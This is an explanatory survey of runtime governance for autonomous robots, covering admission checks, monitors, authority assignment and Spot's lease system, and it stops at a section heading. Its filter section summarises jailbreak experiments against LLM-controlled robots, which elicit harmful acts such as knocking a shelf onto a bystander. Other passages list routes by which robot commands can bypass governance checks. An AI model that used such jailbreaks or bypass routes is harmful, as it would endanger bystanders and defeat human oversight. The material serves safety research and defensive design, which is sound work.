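# Runtime governance of autonomous robots: monitors, authority and human intervention during operation

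## What runtime governance is and what it consists of

Runtime governance of a robot is the set of arrangements that determine, while the robot is working, which actions it may take, who or what controls it, what happens when something goes wrong, and how a person can intervene. Before a robot enters service, engineers work on its safety by training its software, testing it and arguing that it is fit for use. Runtime governance deals with the specific situations this work leaves open, such as how the robot should handle a particular box or respond to a person who has just walked round the corner of an aisle. It covers factory and service robots, legged robots, robots controlled by a learned policy or a language model, and driverless cars.

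In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) define a narrower and more exact version of the idea, which they call policy-constrained execution. A system has this property if every action that the robot's planning software initiates is checked against an explicit set of rules before it runs, and stays open to observation, interruption and intervention until it ends. The second condition is more demanding. A robot that runs unobserved for five minutes does not meet it, even if its plan passed a strict check beforehand.

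Runtime governance draws on two older ideas, supervisory control and runtime verification. In supervisory control, as described by Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a computer closes the control loop by itself while people reprogram it from time to time and keep receiving information from it. Because the fast feedback stays on the machine, a slow radio link delays the next instruction but does not destabilise the motion. Runtime verification is a branch of computer science named after a 2001 workshop. Its practitioners write down a property that a program must satisfy, generate a checking program from it, and compare the events of the running system with the property. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes its use on robots, including in an automated manufacturing competition where their team added checks that robots kept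 to limits on speed and on distance from people.

### The parts of the arrangement

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), the fullest recent survey of the field, divides what makes a robot trustworthy into four layers. The model layer proposes actions. The system layer carries them out and contains the brakes, force limits and other physical protection. The evidence layer contains the tests and arguments that justify using the robot for a given job. The deployment layer keeps that justification valid while the robot is in use, and it includes most of runtime governance.

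Within the deployment layer the survey distinguishes six activities:

- setting the limits of operation and checking each requested action against them;
- monitoring whether the assumptions behind the check still hold;
- assigning authority and arranging for human intervention;
- degrading, recovering and resuming;
- responding to incidents;
- controlling changes to the robot and its software, and revalidating after them.

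The last two mostly happen between runs, but they determine what the robot may do on the next one. The survey presents its grading of robots as an analytical aid, not a certification scheme. Its ordering of the parts is useful, but it reports no experiment of its own, so judging how well any part works requires other evidence.

Yang and colleagues put fast physical protection in the system layer and decisions about its use in the deployment layer. For example, a force limit acts on its own, while the deployment layer determines who may change the limit and who may let the robot continue afterwards. Separating the two makes sense because they run at very different speeds. A designer still has to plan them together, since permission to move is of little use if the brakes can't perform as expected when it was given.

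### The basic terms, with a warehouse robot as example

Consider a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm, which fetches boxes from shelves and takes them to a packing table. It drives at 1.5 m/s. Its system needs 0.3 s from the appearance of a hazard to the start of braking, and it then slows at 2 m/s². These values are illustrative and describe no particular product. The robot's stopping distance is the distance it covers during the reaction time plus the distance it covers while braking:

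d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.45 + 0.56 ≈ 1.01 m

The whole stop takes 1.05 s.

The *main controller* is the capable but not fully verified software that normally drives the robot. A *fallback controller* is simpler and takes over to keep the robot safe; here it might only brake in a straight line and hold the load level. A *monitor* checks the robot, its software or its surroundings and signals when a stated condition no longer holds. The Simplex architecture is one classic combination of the three.

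A monitor should detect when a system is at risk of breaking a safety rule, because waiting until the rule is broken can leave no time to prevent harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains this by distinguishing two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that violates no safety rule at this moment. The safe set is a subset of the constraint set, and a system that starts in it stays in it at all later times under its controller. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash.

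For the warehouse robot, let g be the gap to a person who stands still in the aisle. The constraint set is every state with g ≥ 0. The safe set, with the values above, is every state with g ≥ 0.3v + v²/4. At 1.5 m/s and a gap of 0.8 m, the robot is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, so a monitor that waits for contact, or for a gap of 0.8 m, signals too late. The safe set also depends on the condition of the machine. If worn brakes give only 1 m/s², the stopping distance at the same speed grows to about 1.58 m, and some states that used to be safe no longer are.

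*Authority* is the right to have the robot carry out one's commands at a given moment, and it counts only if the system enforces it. Someone whose stop command the robot's software can ignore does not have authority, even if their job description says they do. The *operating boundary* is the set of tasks, places, speeds, tools, people nearby and system conditions for which somebody has justified the robot's use. Yang and colleagues reject labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad because they leave out variables that change the risk. One of their examples is a warehouse robot that does specified pick-and-place work within validated workspaces, payloads and object classes. Its justification does not extend to a new tool or untested objects.

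A system that leaves the boundary is not necessarily in danger. Fisher and colleagues point out that regulators approve a system on certain assumptions, and that when one of these fails the approval no longer holds, though the system may still be behaving safely. Its safety is then best treated as unknown, which is reason enough to restrict it.

### One command from proposal to resumption

Qin and colleagues break execution into seven stages. Suppose someone asks the warehouse robot for a box from shelf 14. First the planner, which may be a language model, interprets the goal. It then proposes steps: drive to the shelf, locate the box, grasp it, and carry it to the table. The robot has not moved yet, and each step is still a request with parameters such as a target and a speed. Yang and colleagues want such requests to also state their preconditions, expected effects, uncertainty, time limit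 and recovery options, so that the next stage can judge them without interpreting the inside of a neural network.

The third stage is *admission*, which checks, before an action runs, whether present conditions permit it. Qin and colleagues split it into two checks. One determines whether this kind of action may run here at all, and can accept, reject, defer or escalate it to a person. The other examines the action's concrete values and can allow, modify, deny or escalate it. Modifying an action saves a good deal of replanning. If the planner specifies 1.5 m/s in an aisle where two people are working, the second check can lower the speed to 0.5 m/s, which cuts the stopping distance from 1.01 m to about 0.21 m and still lets the robot deliver the box.

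The fourth stage launches the action together with the rules that apply to it, and in the fifth, monitors check what happens against those rules. A person now steps into the aisle. The sixth stage is the response, which Qin and colleagues say can be continuing, pausing with the state preserved, stopping, returning to an earlier safe state or asking a person to decide. In their own example, a mobile robot with an arm pauses when someone enters its surroundings, passes to human supervision and resumes after clearance.

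Resuming after a stop requires a separate decision. The box may have slipped in the gripper during braking, in which case the conditions that justified carrying it no longer hold. Yang and colleagues allow execution to resume only after someone or something has resolved the condition that triggered the stop and renewed the authority to proceed. Similarly, under the EU's Machinery Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2026), releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. After other stoppages, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The seventh stage ends the run by recording what the planner proposed, what the checks allowed and who intervened. The planner uses this record to choose the next step.

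Qin and colleagues tested how much the later stages add to a good initial check by running their pipeline in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. Systems that only filtered plans in advance blocked unauthorised actions about as well as the full pipeline did, but they detected none of the violations that arose during execution. The full pipeline detected 61.3% of them, and it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely after conditions had drifted from 100% to 22.2%. Some improvement was expected, since a system without a monitor cannot detect violations. The size of the improvement transfers poorly to real robots, because the experimenters set the monitor's chance of noticing a violation at 60% on average, and the measured rate was close to that setting.

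### Three positions for a person

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by whether an action would still happen if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate", such as an operator who must confirm each lift of a hazardous container before the robot makes it. If the action goes ahead by default but the person can prevent or change it, the person is a "switch", such as a supervisor who watches the robot on a screen and may override it.

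Requiring a human's approval and allowing a human veto can look almost alike on an interface. On a well-known scale of automation levels, the computer at one level acts only if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the scale treats this as one more increment even though the human's role changes in kind. If the operator is absent, a robot at the first level does nothing, while a robot at the second acts once the time runs out.

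In the third position, the person has no role during operation. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) uses "human-out-of-the-loop" for a process that runs from start to finish without human intervention, supervision or approval. Usage varies, though. Baum and Laux still count someone as "on the loop" if they set the limits in advance and revise them with experience, even if they watch nothing while the machine operates. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, though a person may have adjusted its sensitivity beforehand. "A human on the loop" may therefore refer to someone who can stop the robot now or to someone who chose a threshold last month.

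One person can occupy all three positions towards the same robot, approving some actions, supervising others and having no live part in the rest. The five modes of human authority in the scheme of Qin and colleagues fall into these positions. A person who must approve every action, or only risky ones, is a gate. One who can interrupt the robot or take direct control is a supervisor, and one who only reviews events afterwards has no live role. For autonomous mobile machinery, EU law requires the machine to send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*. Whether a supervisor can intervene effectively depends on information, training and time.

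### How robots differ from software agents

A software agent can usually wait for permission to delete a file because the file stays where it is, but a moving robot keeps moving while the decision is pending. If a remote operator takes two seconds to answer a question about the warehouse robot, the robot travels 3 m before the answer arrives, about three times its stopping distance. Even if the operator refuses permission, the robot must still do something with its speed and its load.

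Physical effects are also hard to undo. Qin and colleagues contrast a blocked message, which leaves no physical trace, with a dropped object, a collision or an excessive force. "Rolling back" a grasp means lowering the box onto the shelf again, which is a new movement with its own risks. Many software actions leave a copy that can be restored, while most robot actions physically change the world. The difference is one of degree, because a software agent can also do things that are hard to take back, such as sending money or publishing a secret.

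The third difference is that stopping can itself do harm. An immediate stop is often right for a stationary arm, but Yang and colleagues note that it may not be for a robot that is balancing, carrying a person, or holding something hot or fragile. It may also be wrong for the warehouse robot when its arm is extended high with a heavy box, because hard braking may throw the load or tip the machine. The EUR-Lex text of the Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and exempts machinery on which such a device would not lessen the risk. It also requires that a power or network failure not cause the machine to drop what it holds. Designers therefore aim for a *minimum-risk condition*, the state with the lowest achievable risk when the task cannot continue, which is not always a standstill.

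### Three time scales

Yang and colleagues ask designers to give each function its own update rate, authority limit, monitor and fallback, because planning runs far more slowly than balance or contact control. They give no figures for the rates, but three rough orders of magnitude are enough for most purposes. The distance the warehouse robot travels at full speed in each time interval shows its practical effect.

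| Time scale | What happens on it | Who or what acts | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Local protection: force limits, collision response, braking | Controllers and hardware on the robot | 0.15 m in 100 ms |
| Seconds | Supervisory control: slowing, replanning, pausing, taking over | Supervisory software, or a person who is already watching | 4.5 m in 3 s |
| Minutes | Authorisation and recovery: approval, inspection, permission to restart | A person with the necessary authority | 180 m in 2 min |

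Hobbs and colleagues describe an aviation incident in which a hazard developed faster than people could stop it. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and radioed him three times to recover, with growing alarm. At the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the problem early and knew what to do, but he had no authority over the aircraft and could only radio the unconscious pilot.

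Delay also makes the robot act on old information. If the warehouse robot's picture of the aisle is 0.2 s old, the robot is already 0.3 m further on than the picture shows, and people in the aisle may have moved too. Yang and colleagues therefore want explicit limits on how old data can be and how long a command stays valid, and they want the robot restricted when it exceeds them.

The slower scales depend on the faster ones. A robot can wait two minutes for a person's approval only in a state that its own controllers can maintain without that person, such as parked with the box lowered and the arm folded. Similarly, Yang and colleagues propose that a robot that loses its connection should lose every permission that relied on the network, while braking, balance and load support keep working on board.

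## Setting the limits of operation and checking each action before it runs

Each limit in a robot's operating boundary has to be written as a condition that a program can test with the data it has at that moment. For example, a permission that ends when the network drops only works if the robot's software can detect the drop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what the boundary should specify: the robot's configuration, tools and payloads, the classes of object it handles, the workspace, the kinds of contact, the distance to people, communications, the types of task and the supervision. The boundary is modelled on the operational design domain of driverless cars, which states the conditions a car's automation is meant for. A robot with an arm needs a longer list that also covers its tools, physical contact with objects and the dynamics of its body.

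For each condition, the designer also has to name the signal that reveals it, the threshold, and the response if the test fails. Part of the warehouse robot's boundary for lifting a box might look like this, again with illustrative values:

| Condition | Signal | Test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Stock record for the box | At most 12 kg | Deny |
| Tool | Gripper's identification number | Matches the gripper used in validation | Deny |
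| People | Distance from the arm to the nearest person | At least the gap needed at the requested speed | Lower the speed, or deny |
| Sensing | Age of the latest laser-scanner reading | At most 0.2 s | Deny |
| Contents | Hazard label in the stock record | No label | Ask the shift supervisor |
| Fallback | Result of the daily brake test | Passed today | Deny |

The last row is easy to leave out. According to the survey, admission should verify that monitoring, protection and fallback are available, as well as that the robot can do the job. For example, a robot whose arm works but whose brakes are untested should not start a lift.

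Rules written for people often need translating before a machine can test them. *LabGuard* (2026) does this for laboratory robots. In its example, a written rule becomes a record with set fields, including the actions it covers (pour, transfer and mix), and a monitor blocks any transfer that would combine hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The translation removes the ambiguity of the written rule, but the monitor cannot reliably block dangerous transfers if the system's data on the flask's contents is wrong.

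### One lift, four decisions

Suppose the planner asks to lift a box from shelf 14 with the hand moving at 0.8 m/s. The arm takes 0.3 s to react to a hazard and then slows at 4 m/s², and the designer assumes that a person may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s until it has stopped. The gap the robot needs at hand speed v is the arm's stopping distance plus the distance the person covers in the meantime:

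S(v) = 0.3v + v²/(2 × 4) + 1.6 × (0.3 + v/4)

At 0.8 m/s this comes to 1.12 m, and at 0.5 m/s to about 0.86 m.

*Allow.* The scanner works and shows nobody within 5 m, so the lift goes ahead at 0.8 m/s.

Admission can also *modify* a request. Suppose someone is packing a trolley 0.9 m from the arm, and the requested speed fails the test but 0.5 m/s passes. Admission then lowers the speed to 0.5 m/s. A changed request needs checking again, because the change can break another condition. For example, a lower grip force is gentler on a hand caught in the gripper but may let the box slip.

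Admission *denies* the lift if the scanner's last reading is 1.5 s old, because the robot has no current evidence that the aisle is empty, though it may well be. A test without fresh data has to count as failed, or a dead scanner would look the same as an empty aisle. Admission also denies the lift if the scanner works and the person stands 0.4 m away, because the formula requires a distance of at least 0.48 m even as v approaches zero.

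The stock record shows a hazard label, and no sensor reading can determine whether this robot should carry the box now. The check therefore *escalates* the request to the shift supervisor, and the arm stays where it is until the supervisor answers.

Each of these decisions is valid only for a limited time. A person just beyond the 5 m that the scanner has cleared could walk to within 1.12 m of the arm in about 2.4 s. If the grasp and lift together take 6 s, the first check covers less than half of the movement, so the system has to repeat the people test while the arm moves.

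Some designs set a standing level of permission instead of deciding on each action separately. *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) uses five execution "gears" to limit what an agent may do at a given moment. In 10,000 simulated episodes of an assembly cell with three robot arms, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, while a single-agent baseline detected 2.1%. The comparison is hard to interpret because the baseline is so weak.

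### Agent, capability package and governance layer

The most explicit published design for admission is the framework of Qin and colleagues. It separates three things that robot software often mixes together. The agent holds the goals, the memory and the current plan, and it can only propose. A capability package is a unit of executable skill, such as grasping or driving to a point. The governance layer holds the active rules, the context (which environment the robot is in and who has authority), the incoming sensor data, and a record of approvals and interruptions. What the robot executes is a function of all of these:

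E = GOV(P, C, Π, Γ, Ω)

Here P is the proposed plan, C the capability package, Π the rules, Γ the context and Ω the observations. Without governance, the formula would be E = P.

The checks depend on each package's declaration, which has eight fields: name, interface, preconditions for starting, postconditions that mark success, required permissions, risk level, rollback method, and permitted environments. In the sample declaration for grasping an object, the inputs are an object number and a grasp position. The object must be visible and the arm ready before the action starts, and the action counts as successful when the object is secured. The package needs permission for manipulation and has a medium risk level. Rollback consists of releasing the object and retracting the arm. The package may run freely in simulation but only with a guard on a real robot.

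Rules take the form "if this condition holds for this package, these parameters and this context, then allow, modify, deny or escalate". The context includes the environment, so the same package can have loose limits in simulation and strict ones near people without anyone rewriting the planner.

The declarations can be wrong or too coarse. Releasing the object is a sensible rollback while the box rests on the shelf, but once the arm has carried it into the aisle, the same routine drops it. A designer would have to split the package in two or make its rollback depend on the box's position. If the value for "object visible" comes from the same camera software that gave the planner wrong information, the check repeats the error.

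### The proof that nothing bypasses the checks, and its assumption

Qin and colleagues prove by contradiction that no request reaches the robot's controllers without passing both admission and the policy check. Suppose one did. The system's only channel runs from the agent through admission and then the policy check to the controllers, so the request must have travelled along it. But admission does not forward requests it refuses, and the policy check does not forward requests it denies or escalates, so the request could not have reached the controllers.

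The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption of a single channel. The team audited 240,000 decision logs and found no bypass under its framework. However, the audit took place in a simulator built with one channel, so it shows that the code follows the design but not that a physical robot has only one channel.

Real robots usually have several routes to the motors. In ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware, any program on the robot's network can publish velocity commands to the topic a motor controller reads, unless developers switch on access control. A technician can move the arm with a hand-held pendant or the manufacturer's service software. A planner that writes its own control code may be able to call the motor driver directly. Other routes are there by design. Qin and colleagues accept that reflexes on sub-millisecond loops must stay in the controller, because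 a governance check would delay them. They also accept that their packages do not fit learned policies that turn camera images straight into continuous motion. For those policies, limits would have to apply to speeds and positions instead of named skills.

A workable requirement is narrower than the theorem. Every route that can start or speed up motion should pass the check, but a stop command should never have to wait for it. The natural place to enforce this is as close to the motors as possible, with a motor controller that rejects any motion command without a valid, unexpired permit. This prevents software from bypassing the check, but the pendant and the service tool need their own rule about who may use them and when.

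The check can also crash, in which case the framework blocks all actions by default. Its designers admit that this can cause failures in time-critical operations. Blocking new commands is not enough when a robot is already moving, because something must still bring the load to rest.

Even a perfect single channel guarantees only that the system checks each request. In the trials, the system's checks approved 17 of 507 unauthorised requests. According to Qin and colleagues, these were context-dependent cases, such as a registered capability used outside its permitted environment.

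### What the simulated trials measured

The trials used a robot arm on a mobile base in Gazebo, a robot simulator. Each trial used a capability drawn from a set of six and an environment profile drawn from a set of four: relaxed simulation, restricted real robot, space shared with people, and test with full logging. Half of the trials included an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, a disturbance could occur during execution, drawn evenly from six kinds: excessive force, excessive speed, too many retries, a failed postcondition, a zone violation, or a person coming too close.

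The checks before execution intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, against 59.5% for fixed rules that ignored context. In a separate run, the full system intercepted 97.2%, compared with 50.9% without the admission stage and 56.7% without the policy check. The system refused no legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clean separation between authorised and unauthorised actions in their simulator, and they expect false refusals in real use.

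The 61.3% detection rate during execution should be read with care because it largely followed from the sensitivities that the experimenters had set, which were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the four profiles. They anticipated the objection that this was circular and reran the trials with sensitivities from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, which confirms that the result follows the input over the whole range but does not show how sensitive a real detector would be. The watcher reacted to people coming too close only in the shared-space profile, and it detected 24.8% of those events, close to that profile's share of the trials.

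The fall in unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2% also seems to come partly from how the experimenters counted violations. With sensitivity at zero, the system detected nothing, yet they counted only 79.6% of violations as unsafe continuations, compared with 100% for a system without a watcher. The detected and unsafe shares add up to 79.6% at every reported setting up to 0.6, and to 96.4% at 0.8 and above. The difference of about 17 percentage points matches the share of violations in which a person came too close, which the watcher ignores unless its sensitivity exceeds 0.7. The most likely explanation is that the simulator left these ignored events out of the unsafe count. If so, 22.2% understates the danger by omitting the violations that matter most to a person in the aisle.

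The system recovered from 90.7% of injected failures, compared with 33.4% for direct execution without governance, although returning to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time. Qin and colleagues tested human override by using a random draw in place of a supervisor's approval. The gate blocked every unapproved request of medium or high risk, while a version without the gate let all of them through. This shows that the gate works as programmed, but the study did not test whether a supervisor would approve the right lifts or answer in time.

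In the simulated experiment, both checks together took less than a microsecond. The team expects message passing in a real ROS 2 system to add 0.1 to 0.5 ms per call. Arm control loops typically run every 1 to 10 ms, so the time needed to compute the decision is rarely an obstacle.

### Filters that act before execution

Several systems focus on the check before execution. An early example is *AutoRT* (2024), in which a large model assigned tasks to a group of robots, based on the scene, to gather training data. The model's prompt included a list of rules called a "robot constitution", and the model critiqued proposed tasks against it. The evaluation focused on the variety and usefulness of the collected data. The model screens a task only before a robot begins it, so this check cannot detect a person who later walks up to the table. It also relies on a language model's judgement of its own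 proposals, with no formal check.

RoboGuard, presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), adds that formal check to guard against jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that a language model ignores its safety training. A second language model, which is not given the user's words, receives general safety rules, a list of the robot's possible actions, and a map of places and objects. From these it writes specific constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. For example, "Do not harm people" might become "never drive to region 2" if the map shows a person there. Software turns the constraints into a state machine and uses it to check the proposed plan step by step. If the plan satisfies the constraints, it runs. Otherwise, the guard replaces it with behaviour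 that does.

The team tried to elicit seven harmful behaviours, including knocking a shelf onto a bystander and blocking an emergency exit, using ten wordings for each and three kinds of simulated environment. An automated jailbreaking method succeeded in 92.3% of attempts without the guard and in 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see the guard's internal state, success rose to 5.2%. The robot still completed all the safe tasks with the guard in place. Removing the second model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack's success from 4.3% to 12.8% in an office setting.

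A theorem guarantees that the resulting plan obeys the constraints, so the failures came from missing or wrong constraints. In some trials, for example, the guard had to recognise that a hammer can serve as a weapon. Like the no-bypass proof, the theorem guarantees that the rules are enforced but does not establish that they are correct.

RoboGuard is also less static than the comparison by Qin and colleagues suggests. They built their re-implementation without a runtime monitor and gave it the same checks as their own system, so its scores are weak evidence about the original. In the original experiments, a robot told to collide with a person first explored an apparently empty area. When it found someone, the guard wrote a new constraint and blocked the approach. However, the guard does not model motion. An action such as "go to region 2" specifies no speed or braking distance, and the guard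 cannot account for a person who steps out between two map updates. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that it needs an accurate map and that temporal logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on the robot's dynamics.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives designers a small language for writing such rules themselves. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One rule is triggered by "pour", checks whether the target is allowed to get wet, and stops the action if it is not. Other responses hand the decision to the user, run a prepared action in place of the proposed one, or make the language model reconsider, so AgentSpec covers all four admission decisions. Checking a rule's conditions took about a millisecond.

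SafeAgentBench is a collection of risky and harmless household tasks. In its worst category, the unprotected agent carried out 78.57% of the hazardous instructions. With hand-written rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The result on hazardous tasks is less impressive than it looks, because the team wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's risks. Twelve rules covered 250 cases, and the pouring rule alone covered 96.

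Rules generated by a language model and tested on unseen cases give a better idea of performance outside the benchmark. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so the rules missed about 29% of unsafe cases. However, one of their tables gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, so the exact error rates are uncertain. One generated rule banned pouring altogether, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. Another did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

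AgentSpec checks rules before an action, after the action returns a result, and at the end of the task. If the warehouse robot's lift is a single action, six seconds pass between the first check and the second. AgentSpec's driving rules come closer to continuous control because a change in the surroundings can trigger them. One rule increases the following distance when a vehicle is less than 10 m ahead. A robot arm could use the same mechanism if its software reported events such as "person within 1.12 m" during the movement, but the protection would depend on the monitor that produces those events.

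### Newer filters and tests on physical robots

Work from 2026 narrows some of these gaps. *GARV* (2026) addresses high-level actions that permit many different movements. For example, "drive to the packing table" may allow a route through an aisle closed to robots. The method checks every route a plan permits and returns either a certificate that they all follow the rules or a route that breaks one. The certificate can be wrong if the map or the description of the actions is inaccurate.

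How much a filter adds also depends on the planner. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate that checks preconditions, such as whether the robot has located an object before it tries to pick it up. The gate blocked 206 faulty actions across four language models and 38 simulated tasks. The rate of successful steps rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that went straight from instruction to action, but the gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already reasoned in a structured way.

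There is much less evidence from physical robots. The journal version of RoboGuard, accepted in February 2026, includes trials on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. The team tried five wordings of each of the seven harmful behaviours, 35 in all. The jailbreaking attack succeeded every time without the guard and never with it, and the robot completed all ten safe tasks. Even if the 35 trials were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence, and variations on seven behaviours are not fully independent. The trials counted the harmful plans that the robot carried out, but did not measure how close it came to anyone.

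*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, a system that decides whether to authorise a task, verifies the plan with a logic solver, and keeps checking set conditions while the robot's code runs. The evaluation covered 230 benchmark tasks, 30 simulated scenarios and a physical robot. Such combinations of checks are still uncommon. A literature review, *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), surveyed eleven bodies of work and found none that provides one complete layer linking a model's output, evidence about the robot's state, physical limits and permission to act.

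## Deciding who holds control at each moment

Admission can approve two commands that conflict. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner sends a command to drive on to shelf 14 while a supervisor at a screen sends one to back up a metre. Each movement is safe by itself and passes the checks, but the robot can make only one of them. The system needs a rule for choosing between them before the conflict arises, because at 1.5 m/s the robot covers its stopping distance in about 0.7 s.

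### Levels of automation and adjustable autonomy

Early work on dividing control between humans and machines graded machines by how much they do without a person. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human–robot interaction, reproduces the most widely cited scale, by Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts first and always informs the human afterwards. At level 8 it informs the human only on request, and at level 9 only when its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it acts without any reference to the human.

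A level gives little information about who controls a particular robot at a given moment. Miller and Parasuraman, two human-factors researchers, noted that such scales work best when applied to each subtask, and that a level for a whole system is an average. The warehouse robot may brake at level 7, drive at level 6 and lift a hazardous box at level 5, all within a minute. A technician who knows only that it is a "level 6 robot" can't tell whether the arm will wait for approval.

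The scale also doesn't specify who the human is. At level 5 somebody has to approve, but if two supervisors have tablets, each may assume the other is handling the approval.

Research on adjustable autonomy dropped the idea of a fixed level of autonomy. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) describes systems that shift control according to task demands, communication delays or the operator's workload, and others that respond to human performance, trust or safety thresholds. Under the related idea of mixed initiative, the person and the robot each contribute what they do best at the time. Because control can then change from one second to the next, the system has to record who currently holds it and restrict who may reassign it.

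Neglect tolerance, an older but still useful measure, is how long people can leave a robot without interacting with it. If the warehouse robot can operate without interaction for ten seconds in a busy aisle, a transfer that leaves it without a controller for thirty seconds is unacceptable, whatever the robot's nominal level of autonomy.

### Four ways to assign control

In the simplest arrangement, one party holds control at a time. The system carries out that party's motion commands and refuses all others. This is easy to test, and events are easy to reconstruct afterwards, because every movement traces back to one source. But if the holder disappears, nobody can steer the robot until the system detects the loss and lets someone else take control.

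A fixed priority order ranks the command sources, for example with the hand-held pendant above the remote supervisor and the supervisor above the planner. The robot follows the highest-ranked source that is currently sending commands. A technician beside the arm can therefore use the pendant to take control instantly, without asking anyone. However, the rank belongs to the device, and the person holding it may know the least about the situation. Another problem is that control passes to the next source when a higher-ranked one stops sending. If a supervisor is steering round a spill and the joystick link drops for half a second, the planner may resume its old route through the spill. A designer can avoid this by making the robot stop when the source in control drops out.

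Blending combines the commands. In its simplest form, the executed command is

u = β·u_human + (1 − β)·u_robot

where β is the human's share, between 0 and 1. Blending can help with fine positioning, where a person supplies the direction and the software smooths the movement. But if a pallet blocks the aisle and the person steers left while the software steers right, an equal blend goes straight into the pallet. Banik and Hovakimyan object that blending depends on predicting the person's intention correctly and on hand-tuned rules, often with no guarantee of stability. It also needs human input at every step. And neither party has authority in the strict sense, because the robot carries out neither party's command as given.

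Under negotiated transfer, control moves only after an exchange of messages. MAVLink, a message format for drones and their ground stations, includes a basic version in which a station requests or releases control, and the drone can refuse with a code meaning that it is already under control. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, June 2026) proposes a fuller version for the ground-station program QGroundControl. One primary station has exclusive manual control, and another station can take over through a handshake. Secondary stations can still send commands and missions, so exclusive control seems to cover only the joystick, and two people could still give the drone incompatible instructions. The developer tested the change in simulation with four stations.

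Negotiating a transfer of control gives the next holder a chance to prepare, but it takes time, and a holder who doesn't answer can block it. Waymo and Tesla face the same choice when they divide control between a car and remote staff. For the warehouse robot, a sensible arrangement is to have a single holder control motion, negotiate planned transfers, and let a short list of people take control without asking.

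### The lease on Boston Dynamics' Spot

Only one client program at a time can control Spot, a four-legged robot. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes this control as a numbered lease. A client, such as the operator's tablet or a script that runs an inspection round, needs the lease to command the robot but not to read its camera images or state.

The inspection script first acquires the lease, which it can do if nobody else owns it. Suppose it receives lease number 5. It then attaches the lease to each command. The service that receives the command checks that the lease is genuine, covers the right part of the robot and is the newest one known. If any check fails, the service rejects the command and reports the reason and the current owner.

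The script may delegate work to other services, such as navigation. Each delegation appends a number, so lease [5] becomes [5, 1]. The first number determines ownership, so [6, 1] is newer than [5, 13]. Among commands from the same owner, the later numbers determine which one the robot should execute. The robot should therefore execute a command marked [5, 1, 11] over one marked [5, 1, 10], even if a slow network delivers [5, 1, 10] last.

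The script keeps sending "keep-alive" signals while it works. If these stop for long enough, the lease becomes stale and another client may acquire it. If the script reconnects before another client does so, the lease becomes fresh again and the script continues. When the job ends, the script returns the lease so that the next client does not have to wait for the timeout. A service that only borrowed the lease, such as navigation, should not return it.

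Finally, a client can take the lease by force while another is using it. If the operator's tablet does this, it becomes the owner under a higher number, and the robot rejects the script's next command as out of date. Boston Dynamics tells developers to reserve forced takeovers for a human who knows what they are taking control from. The system does not appear to enforce this, since the documentation describes no check on who is behind the request.

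A stale lease lets other clients take ownership of the robot, but it does not by itself stop the robot. To make the robot stop if a client fails, Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages clients to send short-lived commands and keep renewing them. If each driving command to the warehouse robot lasts 0.5 s and the link fails just after one arrives, the robot travels 0.75 m before the command expires and at most another 1.01 m while it reacts and brakes. If each command lasted 10 s, the robot could travel 16 m before stopping.

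Spot's lease can also be divided among the legs, arm and gripper, so that different clients control different parts. On the warehouse robot, this would let a remote worker operate the gripper while the navigation software drives. It also creates a risk that neither lease holder sees, because driving with the arm extended can tip the robot even if each command is acceptable alone. Admission therefore has to check the commands in combination.

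Because the lease identifies a program rather than a person, it can show that tablet B owns the robot but not that anyone is looking at tablet B.

### One holder for motion, many for stopping

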